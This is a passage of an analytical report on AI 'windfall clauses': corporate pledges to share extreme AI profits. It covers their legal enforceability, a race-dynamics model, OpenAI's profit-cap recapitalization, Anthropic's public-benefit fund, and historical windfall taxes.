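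The 20 percent rate would begin at a profit of $1.17 trillion, more than seven times Alphabet's. A company earning just under that would owe about $10.5 billion, less than 1 percent of its profit. A clause with these brackets is therefore a kind of insurance against an extreme outcome and would raise little revenue otherwise.

### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company that signs the clause benefits at once and pays much later, if at all. Customers may view the company more favorably. Researchers may prefer to work there, perhaps for less money. One study they cite found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. Governments may also be less inclined to tax the company heavily or seize its assets, especially foreign governments whose citizens expect a share.

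An early promise is easier to obtain because nobody yet knows which company will win. Once a company sees a windfall coming, signing means giving up money it expects to have. Union Minière, a Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo for the first atomic bombs, tried to give money away after its windfall had arrived. It had made so much that it feared criticism and nationalization, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a check to support social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

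Signing can also put a company at a disadvantage, because investors may prefer a rival that has promised nothing. The companies most willing to share would then struggle to raise money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in nonvoting shares and giving new investors first claim on the profits. They admit that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it cannot avoid distorting investment in this way.

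### Whether directors may sign away the money

Company directors are supposed to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware lets companies give to charity, and its courts apply the business judgment rule, under which judges rarely second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a personal stake. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe counted seven cases in which shareholders had challenged corporate giving, all of which the companies won.

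Delaware courts also require gifts to be reasonable in size. As a guide, they use the limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, which was 10 percent of taxable income when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case they found on the size of gifts, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum was worth 7 percent of the company's net income or more than 15 percent. The court approved the settlement without deciding which figure was right. If a company's profits equaled 2 percent of gross world product, the formula would require it to give away about 10 percent of them. At higher profits, the share would be well above the guideline.

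O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. In hindsight, the options would look absurd for a company valued at only $100 million earlier that year, but they were probably a sensible form of pay at the time.

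"The Windfall Clause" estimates the expected cost of a clause by supposing that a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion example in 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10 percent a year, those payments are worth $64.9 billion in 2019, and a 1 percent chance of owing them is worth $649 million, about 60 percent more than Gilead's gifts in 2015. This calculation understates the cost because it multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method divides by 1.1, which gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either sum.

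Another legal problem is that courts often refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift. The distributor could promise something in return, such as publicity for the signatory, which would make the clause an ordinary contract. Otherwise, the distributor could rely on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that makes some promises binding because other people can be expected to act on them. For charitable pledges, the *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, doesn't require proof that anyone acted. California and New York do require that proof, but setting up an organization to receive the money should be enough.

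Shareholders would probably have only three years to sue over the clause. Delaware courts usually apply that limit to claims that directors breached their duties, and the period starts when the company signs the contract. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986 and argued that each payment was a new wrong. The court disagreed because the company was just paying what the contract required. By the same reasoning, a shareholder would probably be too late to sue over the clause decades later, when the money comes due.

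The legal case for a windfall clause is good, though no court has tested it on a promise of this kind. It is probably stronger for Anthropic. Anthropic explains in its registration statement that it is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors would therefore not have to defend a clause solely as good business.

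### Is a windfall still improbable?

The argument from expected cost depends on a windfall being unlikely, and company valuations have changed greatly since 2020. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*), and its public share offering in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Alphabet's market value was $4.7 trillion in April, according to the financial site Caproasia.

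By a rough calculation, a price of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic would imply a 22 percent chance of a windfall. Suppose that in ten years the company will either earn $1.17 trillion a year, which is 1 percent of today's gross world product, or be worth nothing. If investors then pay 15 times annual profit, the successful company would be worth about $17.6 trillion. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that is $6.8 trillion today, and $1.5 trillion is 22 percent of that amount.

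That figure is close to an upper limit under these assumptions, because Anthropic could be worth a lot without a windfall. At the same multiple, a company that reliably earned $100 billion a year would be worth $1.5 trillion without reaching the formula's first threshold. Valuations in 2026 are therefore consistent with almost no chance of a windfall, but also with a chance many times greater than the 1 percent in the 2020 example.

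The expected cost varies widely within that range. If a windfall brought profits of 2 percent of today's gross world product, starting in ten years and continuing forever, the clause would cost about $245 billion a year. Each percentage point of probability adds about $10 billion to the clause's present cost, so for a company that put its chances at 5 percent, the expected cost today would be about $50 billion. Directors could still defend that, particularly at a public benefit corporation, but not by comparing it to an ordinary year of corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach directors' duties if a windfall were imminent.

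### A model of the race

A company might also sign because it fears that competition will reduce safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to an earlier mathematical model of companies racing to build AI that transforms society.

In the model, each company has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. The companies all share a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where they don't mind losing to a rival, to 1, where they mind it as much as disaster.

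When everyone knows everyone else's capability, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A company with a small lead over a bitter rival therefore has to sacrifice safety. A windfall clause makes losing less bad because part of the winner's profits goes to causes the losers also value to some degree. If the winner gives away a share g of its profits, and d measures how much companies dislike the donations on the same scale as enmity, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − g) / (1 − g × d).

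The table shows this calculation for a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and a dislike of donations of 0.2. A winner that faced no risk of disaster and kept all its profits would have a payoff of 1.

| Share of profits pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 |

The winner does best by pledging about 65 percent, because the extra safety is worth more to it than the money it gives up. The losers gain too. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one bound.

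In the model, companies often gain by joining the clause even before they know who is ahead. In the main example, with two companies and enmity of 0.5, the average risk of disaster without a clause is about 23 percent. Both companies would rather pledge their entire windfall than have no clause if their dislike of the donations is at most about 0.4. Joining is more attractive when the race is more dangerous, for instance when there are more competitors.

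Once it is clear which company is ahead, that company often still prefers the clause to having no clause, though it would like to renegotiate a smaller pledge. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would have little reason to withdraw. But a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe without the clause only loses money by staying in, and it is also the company most likely to earn a windfall.

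The model's promising results come from pledges much larger than those in the 2020 formula. Under that formula, a company with profits of 2 percent of gross world product would give away about 10 percent of them, which in the table raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40 to 44 percent. The model also assumes that the winner pays what it promised, which is the hardest part of the problem. It has a single winner, and the clause takes effect only if every company agrees. Bova and colleagues leave competitors other than companies and cross-border agreements to later work. The model gives a reason rivals might want a clause, but it is weak evidence that they would sign one.

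### A pledge or a tax

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer a pledge to a tax in some circumstances because they consider a global tax politically out of reach, while a company can sign a contract whenever it likes. Companies may also accept a donation more readily than a tax, since they earn no praise for obeying tax law. A company that has already earned a windfall could spend heavily on lobbying against a new tax, so it is useful to secure its pledge beforehand. O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose taxing windfalls, and a private contract could not stop a government from doing so.

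Their other main reason is that a distributor could send the money to poorer countries, where the same dollar can do more good. Governments spend most of their tax revenue on their own citizens, and the winning companies will probably be based in countries that are already rich. The clause therefore has a real advantage over the national taxes that governments can collect now.

The reply is that a tax lets voters decide, through the governments they elect, how much a company pays and what the money is for. Under a windfall clause, the company agrees to the rate and helps choose the distributor, and people who depend on the money cannot vote out the company or the distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that democratic decisions about redistribution are often more legitimate and that companies might comply better with a tax. To give the public a voice, they suggest electing some of the people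 who distribute the money, involving international organizations, or letting individuals challenge spending in court.

Those measures would help with the spending but would not give the public a say in the rate or in how the company uses its AI. The proposal presents the clause as a complement to taxation, yet one benefit it offers signatories is a lower risk of heavy taxes. The public could lose money if the clause persuaded lawmakers to drop a tax that would have raised more. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the clause, perhaps with an independent body to judge whether a tax qualifies. Preferring such a tax to the clause seems right, but the body would need the trust of both the companies and the governments whose taxes it judged.

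### Has anyone signed?

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. In his 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that a few organizations had generally reacted positively to informal pitches. The idea of sharing AI wealth has since become more popular with AI companies. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that both companies were sketching plans to do so before selling shares to the public.

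The closest thing to a windfall clause is a fund that Anthropic announced in October 2026. The company committed 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and said that its board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Canelakes reports that the first 5 percent was worth about $74 billion on November 23. If the baseline is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could first add 2 percent at about $124.50 a share. The company would then be worth about $2.2 trillion, and the extra 2 percent about $45 billion.

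The fund resembles one variant in the 2020 proposal, in which a company gives shares instead of cash as it grows. The fund already holds far more than the formula would collect from any company today, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic making a profit. But the additional shares are at the board's discretion, and the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so it can't demand payment as an independent distributor could. Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. The registration statement calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

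## What happens if a company breaks its promise

A company signs a windfall clause years before it owes any large payment. When one falls due, the company has a strong reason to look for a way out and enough money to hire excellent lawyers. It could arrange its affairs so that it never owes the money, refuse to pay and fight the claim in court, or persuade the other party to release it. OpenAI did something close to the last of these in 2025, when the nonprofit that stood to gain from a limit on investors' profits gave up the limit in exchange for shares.

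### Moving or spending the profit

A signatory might let another company in its group earn the profit. *The Windfall Clause* proposes binding the parent company at the top of the group, since the clause counts subsidiaries' profits. Accounting rules help because they require a parent to include the earnings of majority-owned subsidiaries in its own accounts. If instead only Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, signed, the profits from its models could appear in Google's advertising business and the laboratory might owe nothing.

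A company also could not avoid the payment by distributing its profit to shareholders first. American companies may pay dividends only out of their surplus, which should take account of debts such as a binding windfall payment. English companies may pay dividends only out of profits. The payment is also calculated on profit before dividends, so a dividend would not reduce the debt, only the cash available to pay it.

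Spending is harder to prevent. In the formula's 20 percent bracket, the company keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar of profit, ignoring tax. If it instead spends that dollar on research worth 85 cents to its shareholders, they gain 5 cents and the distributor gets nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues mention unnecessary capital spending as a risk. Their brackets give a company no reason to waste money, but it can still have a reason to reinvest its profit, and doing so would not break its promise.

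### Selling the technology early

The company could also sell its technology to a firm that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders would gain nothing from this unless the buyer paid more than the technology was worth. In their example, the clause takes two-thirds of the technology's value, which is more than their own formula ever would. If the technology is worth $3 trillion, shareholders keep $1 trillion by holding on to it. If the company sells it for $2.4 trillion, the price counts as profit, so the clause takes two-thirds and shareholders get $800 billion. If the buyer pays more than $3 trillion, both the shareholders and the distributor gain.

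This argument assumes that the sale price reflects what the technology will earn. John Bridge replied that a company could sell or license its technology before anyone could prove its value. He examined the clause under English law in *England & Wales & Windfalls* and a companion essay. Bridge wrote as a law student, urged others to get a barrister's opinion and shelved the project in 2023, but his work is still useful because it follows a breach through to court.

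In one example, a majority shareholder of company A privately believes that one of A's divisions has an 80 percent chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder makes A sell the division to company B, which has signed nothing, in return for shares in B. A then gives those shares to its shareholders. If the windfall comes, B earns it, and A's shareholders get their part without paying the distributor.

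The maneuver pays only if A's shareholders end up with nearly all of B. Suppose the market values the division at $50 billion, too little to reach the formula's first threshold. If B was also worth $50 billion before the deal, A's shareholders would own half of B afterwards and lose half of the windfall to B's other owners. The formula takes roughly 10 percent when profits are 2 percent of gross world product. To lose less than that, A's shareholders would need B to be worth less than about $5.6 billion before the deal. A buyer that small might look like a sham, and English courts can enforce a promise against a sham company set up to evade it. But large investment funds own shares in many technology companies, and if the same funds owned both A and B, they would lose little to outsiders.

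The distributor could argue that such a sale was in bad faith. American law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, but English courts rarely do, and have often interpreted even written good-faith clauses narrowly. Bridge therefore recommends adding specific prohibitions, such as a ban on transferring technology rights to another firm in return for shares without giving the distributor a day's notice. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the sale. This is probably his most practical suggestion, though a day gives the distributor little time to judge whether the software will be worth trillions.

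A company might even welcome a finding that its promise was illegal, because paying one fine could be cheaper than paying the distributor every year. UK competition law voids arrangements between firms that distort trade, and the regulator can fine each firm up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The regulator might treat windfall clauses as such an arrangement if AI companies publicly urged one another to sign them. Bridge thinks this is unlikely. The risk would be higher for the version that Bova and colleagues modeled, which takes effect only if every competitor signs.

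### What an English court could order

Companies around the world choose English law for their international contracts, and other common-law countries have broadly similar rules on broken contracts. If a company refuses to pay after the windfall arrives, the distributor has a fairly easy case, because the accounts show the profit and the formula gives the amount owed. A breach before the windfall, such as an early sale, is much harder to remedy.

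The usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The court counts only losses that both sides could have foreseen, when they signed, as "not unlikely" to result from a breach. When the loss depends on something that has not happened, the court estimates the chance that it would have happened and awards that fraction of the loss. If it considers the chance "remote speculation", it awards nothing.

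Suppose a windfall would have brought the distributor payments worth $500 billion. A judge who put the chance of a windfall at 20 percent would award $100 billion, and one who put it at 1 percent would award $5 billion. A judge who found the idea fanciful would award nothing. To win a large award, the distributor would have to prove a technical forecast using evidence held mostly by the company.

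The directors' defense for signing is that a windfall was improbable. If the company later breaks the promise, its lawyers can use the same reasoning to argue that the loss was too remote to count.

Instead of awarding damages, a court can order the company to do what it promised (specific performance). English courts do this only when damages would be inadequate, and they usually consider damages adequate for a promise to pay money. They will not give this remedy to someone who offered nothing in return for the promise. They also will not make a company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so if the company sold the technology early to such a buyer, the distributor could not get it.

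The two sides cannot solve the problem just by agreeing on an enormous payment for any breach, because English courts do not enforce penalties. A penalty is a term that makes the party in breach pay an amount "out of all proportion" to the other side's legitimate interest in performance.

### Repairing the contract

Bridge suggested several ways to strengthen the clause, and he was open about their weaknesses.

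**Expert determination.** A panel chosen in advance could decide how likely a windfall was, and courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the company would push for skeptics on the panel, and experts disagree widely about AI. The company would also know more about its technology than the panel did, and could break the promise whenever it thought the panel's estimate was too low.

The contract could include an agreed statement that a windfall is not remote speculation, which might stop the company from claiming otherwise. Bridge thought a court would more likely than not treat this as a penalty, since it could make the company pay billions for breaking a contract that might never have required it to pay anything.

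If the distributor gives the company something of value in return for its promise, which lawyers call consideration, it can at least ask for specific performance, a court order to keep the promise. A small payment or help with the company's other donations would be enough. The court could still decide that damages are adequate. Offering publicity instead might increase the competition-law risk.

An English court is more likely to order a company to hand over promised shares if it considers them unique, so the shares would need features that nobody could buy on the stock market. Under Britain's default rules, a company needs the support of 75 percent of shareholder votes to create a new class of shares and issue it to an outsider. Such an order would also be of limited use if the company had already sold its best technology.

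Payment in shares looks the most promising of these, partly because the distributor could receive some at signing, without having to prove anything about the future. Bridge also advises companies to consider another country's law, and warns companies outside England against choosing English law for a windfall clause.

Delaware law offers the distributor some protection against shareholders who ask a court to block a payment, because judges there weigh the harm a court order would do to innocent third parties. In a case about the sale of the energy company El Paso, the court found that shareholders would probably win their claim but refused to rewrite the merger contract, because the buyer had never agreed to the terms they wanted. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the same reasoning to protect a distributor. But that reasoning would not help much if the company itself decided not to pay.

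### When refusing to pay is cheaper

A simple calculation shows how much enforcement a windfall clause needs. Let D be the debt, p the chance that a court enforces it, and C the cost to the company of refusing, including legal fees and damage to its reputation. A company that pays loses D. A company that refuses loses C for certain and D with probability p, or pD + C on average. Refusing is cheaper when

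p < 1 − C/D.

The table uses the debt of $488 billion from the example of a company with $5 trillion in annual profits.

| Legal and reputational cost | Refusing is cheaper if the chance of enforcement is below |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | 99% |
| $50 billion | 90% |
| $100 billion | 80% |
| $250 billion | 49% |
| $400 billion | 18% |

Legal fees alone would hardly deter a company from breaking its promise, so deterrence depends heavily on reputation. If a boycott cut the company's profits by a tenth, it would lose about $500 billion, and refusing to pay would be a mistake even if no court ever enforced the debt. But a company that profitable may have few competitors, and its customers might not be able to switch to another supplier.

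A new debt also comes due every year. If one refusal ended the payments for good, D would be the present value of all of them, about $4.9 trillion at a 10 percent discount rate. A one-time cost of $250 billion would then deter refusal only if the chance of enforcement were above 95 percent.

Tax offices have an advantage because they can add fines. If the fine is a fraction f of the debt D, and refusing to pay costs the company C whatever the outcome, refusing is cheaper only when the probability p of being forced to pay is below (1 − C/D) / (1 + f). US tax law adds 75 percent for civil fraud. With a debt of $500 billion and a refusal cost of $50 billion, a fine of that size lowers the threshold from 90 to 51 percent. The English rule against penalties would probably stop a distributor from writing such a fine into its contract.

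These calculations assume the company cares only about money, though its staff or directors might insist on keeping the promise. But the chance of enforcement could also be low. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful organizations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. Each would help somewhat, but the last depends on the company's cooperation.

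### How OpenAI's profit cap ended

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company that could take money from investors but capped their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

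In 2024 OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer oversee. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and the Japanese firm SoftBank made part of a large investment depend on it. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It still planned to replace the capped claims with ordinary shares.

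OpenAI completed this exchange, called a recapitalization, in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. At the end of 2025, the foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to more shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

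OpenAI escaped the cap without defying a court, because the nonprofit entitled to the excess profits accepted shares instead. The nonprofit also controlled the company that wanted the cap removed, so largely the same people were in charge on both sides of the bargain. None of the remedies in Bridge's essays would have helped, because they all depend on a distributor that wants to enforce its rights.

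### What the attorneys general required

The public's main protection was charity law. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could ask a court to stop a deal that misused charitable assets but could not dictate its terms, so they used the threat of a lawsuit to negotiate.

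Jennings set several conditions for not objecting. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. The foundation also gets access to the company's technology and staff, and within a year at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.

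California's conditions overlap with these. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had also secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting the foundation's powers, and senior people at the company must report to them every quarter on its progress toward the mission. Both attorneys general kept the right to go to court.

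These conditions mostly concern control and safety. Jennings's published list includes no limit on investors' returns and no minimum amount the foundation must give away.

Critics doubt that the foundation controls the company in practice. In October 2026, *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, counted only two of the foundation's 11 directors who were not also on the company's board. One was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for a second independent director. The coalition Not For Private Gain notes that the foundation does not have the exclusive right to dismiss the company's directors.

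Later events have made the cap's return less likely. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share offering in June 2026 (Grinstein 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). Elon Musk, an early backer, had by then lost a case in which he claimed that OpenAI was abandoning its original mission. Public shareholders who had bought uncapped shares would almost certainly demand compensation for a new cap. However, the foundation could still control the board even if it sold its entire 26 percent stake, because it holds a special "Class N" share (Bracy 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

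### Whether the public lost money

The cap would have paid the nonprofit most if OpenAI became enormously profitable, while an ordinary shareholding pays something at any level of success. The comparison in the table assumes that investors are paid first and that their capped claims total $1 trillion, which is an invented figure. It leaves out the warrant.

| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
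|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The cap becomes better for the nonprofit once total payments pass about $1.35 trillion if claims are $1 trillion, or about $13.5 trillion if claims are $10 trillion. The public therefore gave up the most in the outcome the cap was meant for. The warrant should return some of that loss, but only after the share price rises tenfold.

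The best argument for shares is that the cap might not have survived. At total payments of $5 trillion, the cap is worth more than the shares only if OpenAI has more than about a one-in-three chance of honoring it. Even that may be optimistic, because investors were already pressing to remove the cap when far less money was at stake. Shares are also useful sooner, because the foundation can sell them. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the most recent eight months of 2026. That $1 billion is only about 0.6 percent of its holdings.

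The exchange was probably good for the foundation if OpenAI becomes an ordinary technology giant and bad for the public if it earns a true windfall. A promise meant for a windfall needs an independent party that can refuse to release the company from it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe one possibility, taken from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which a charity's founding documents give an outside party the right to monitor its managers and sue them if they neglect its purpose. Someone with that right could have asked a court whether 26 percent of the company was a fair price for the cap.

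## National windfall taxes, in cash and in shares

A government can take part of a company's windfall even if the company never promised to share it. The usual method is a windfall tax, which *Is it time for a windfall tax?* (Adam, 2022) describes as typically a one-off, retrospective charge on a group that has received a windfall. Britain taxed its banks this way in 1981 and its privatized utilities in 1997.

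The hard part of a windfall tax is telling a windfall from ordinary profit. This is even harder with AI developers, because some of the most valuable ones report losses. Some American reformers would therefore collect shares instead of cash.

### What counts as excess profit

Every windfall tax needs a benchmark for normal profit. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, the European Union used each company's own past profits. Oil, gas, coal and refining companies owed at least 33 percent of any profit more than 20 percent above their 2018 to 2021 average. A refiner that had averaged €100 million and then earned €300 million would have owed at least 33 percent of €180 million, or €59.4 million. Tax offices already had the figures they needed, but the method is harsh on companies that did badly in the base years.

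Another benchmark is the normal return, meaning what investors could have earned by putting the same capital into something else of similar risk. The tax is then

rate × (profit − normal return × capital).

If a normal return is 10 percent, a company with $50 billion of capital and a profit of $12 billion has an excess profit of $7 billion, and a 40 percent tax on that excess collects $2.8 billion. The United States taxed companies in roughly this way during the First World War. This formula comes closest to what economists mean by a windfall, but officials have to decide how much capital a company has and what return is normal.

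A government can also tax the amount by which a price exceeds a base price, as the United States did with crude oil from 1980. If the base price was $20 a barrel and the oil sold for $35, a producer taxed at 70 percent owed $10.50 a barrel, whether or not it made a profit.

### Why investors might not mind, and why they would

Gordon and Patel's argument that taxing a true windfall leaves investment intact follows from the second formula. Suppose investors will put $100 million into a project only if they expect to get at least $110 million back, and the government takes half of everything above $110 million. A project that returns $130 million pays $10 million in tax and leaves investors with $120 million, so it is still worth doing. A project that returns exactly $110 million pays nothing, so the tax never pushes a project's return below the amount investors require.

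AI development is much riskier than that. Suppose instead that a $100 million project has a one in ten chance of returning $1.2 billion and otherwise returns nothing. On average it returns $120 million, so investors who care only about the average will fund it.

| Tax rule | Average left for investors | Do they invest? |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $120 million | Yes |
| Half of any return above $110 million | $65.5 million | No |
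| The same, and the government pays half of any shortfall below $110 million | $115 million | Yes |

Most of the successful project's profit is the reward for taking a risk that usually ends in failure, though it looks like an enormous windfall. To tax only the excess profit, the government would have to pay $55 million to each failed project, and few politicians would want to give that money to a bankrupt AI company.

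A tax on past profits cannot change the investments that produced them. Chennells concludes in *The windfall tax* that Britain's 1997 tax should have been efficient for that reason, provided people believed the government that it was a one-off. Britain's 2022 levy on oil and gas companies applied to future profits, and the Institute for Government expected it to distort their behavior more than a retrospective tax would have. Economics Observatory's *Levies on energy profits* reports that most researchers oppose windfall taxes, especially on future profits, because they make investment riskier and encourage companies to move to countries with more stable tax rules.

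A retrospective tax can also discourage investment, because investors who have seen one may expect another. This matters a great deal for AI companies, which still need to raise huge sums.

### What past windfall taxes raised

US price controls held down domestic oil prices during the 1970s. When the government phased them out, Congress taxed part of the gain. *Windfall profit tax*, a conference paper, explains that the law divided oil into three tiers, each with its own tax rate and a base price that officials adjusted every quarter.

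The US crude oil windfall profit tax raised $80 billion between 1980 and 1988, far short of the projected $393 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*. Companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, which reduced their ordinary income tax, so the net gain was only about $38 billion. The forecast for net revenue had been $175 billion, according to Tax Notes' *CRS Finds That Windfall Profit Tax on Crude Is 'No Cash Cow'*. Other forecasters had expected less from the start. Tax Notes (2005) gives a projection of roughly $225 billion for 1980 to 1991, but the tax fell well short of that too.

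Forecasters had assumed that the price of oil would keep rising. Instead it fell, and in 1986 it dropped below the base prices, so the tax raised nothing. Congress repealed the tax in 1988.

Collection was fairly easy because the first buyer of the oil usually withheld the tax and sent it to the government. The tiers and exemptions caused more trouble. About a third of domestic oil was exempt in 1985. The tax also discouraged some drilling. The Tax Foundation cites estimates that the tax reduced American oil production by 1.2 to 4.8 percent from 1980 to 1986, depending on how strongly producers are assumed to respond to price.

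Britain's tax on utilities raised almost exactly what the government expected. The Labour government elected in 1997 argued that its Conservative predecessor had sold the companies too cheaply. FX Empire's *What is a windfall tax and when has Britain used it?* explains that each company paid 23 percent of the difference between its value when the government sold it and a later value. The Treasury calculated the later value as nine times the company's average annual profit in its first years after privatization. A minister forecast that the tax would raise £5.2 billion in total (Hansard (1997)). The next year, he reported that the first of two installments had raised £2.6 billion and that he expected the same from the second (Hansard (1998)).

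The government could predict the revenue because the profits and sale prices were already on record. The tax also fell on only a few dozen companies, none of which could move its water pipes or power lines abroad.

But the formula was crude. The Independent's *Budget '97* (1997) reported that investors had paid 11 times annual profit for the telephone company BT but only 5 times for water companies. Under the formula's multiple of nine, a water company with a steady profit of £100 million had a "windfall" of £400 million and owed £92 million, even if its profit had never exceeded what investors expected. A company sold at 11 times profit owed nothing until its profit had grown by 22 percent. An analyst complained to the newspaper that the formula treated companies that had become more efficient the same as companies the government had sold too cheaply.

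Chennells adds that the tax missed many of the people who gained. Investors who bought the shares cheaply and sold them before 1997 kept their profit, and whoever owned the shares in 1997 bore the tax. An AI windfall tax would have the same flaw. An early Anthropic investor who sold in November 2026 would pay nothing, while a pension fund that bought at the offer price would bear part of the tax.

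The European Commission expected the EU's 2022 contribution to raise about €25 billion. Any total for what it raised combines different taxes, because governments could substitute an "equivalent national measure" with its own rate and tax base. The law was also adopted in an emergency, which is a poor time to settle who has the power to tax. EU tax measures normally need every member's consent, but ministers adopted this one by majority under emergency powers, and subsidiaries of ExxonMobil challenged it in court.

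### A trillion-dollar company with no profit to tax

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows what happens when a government applies these definitions to AI. The company took in $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Operating expenses of $17.5 billion left it with an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed computing bought on expensive short-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations.

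The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the right to make that exchange, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes an earlier loss of about $80 billion to the same cause and considers the company profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

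Tax offices do not have to accept a company's accounting profit. US tax law generally doesn't let a company deduct a rise in the value of its own notes, so the huge net loss probably makes little difference to Anthropic's tax bill. But even a 100 percent windfall tax would raise nothing from an operating loss. Once Anthropic becomes profitable, it can use most past losses to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in a year.

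A government could change the rules to tax profit before stock-based pay and the charitable charges are deducted. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating profit by this measure was about $2.6 billion for the quarter, a margin of 15 percent. A 50 percent tax on a full year of profit at that level would raise about $5 billion, or a third of 1 percent of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation in its share offering.

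OpenAI is no better a target for a windfall tax. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, based on accounts that a journalist obtained. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is also a part-owner. For now, much of the profit from the AI boom goes to suppliers.

A past-average formula would collect a great deal from those suppliers. Nvidia earned an average of about $33 billion a year before tax in the four years to January 2025, and about $140 billion the following year. Under the EU's formula, about $100 billion of that would count as excess, and Nvidia would owe roughly $33 billion, more than a hundred times what the windfall clause's formula would collect. But the benchmark would need regular revision, and if officials used the latest four years each time, Nvidia's boom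 profits would soon count as normal.

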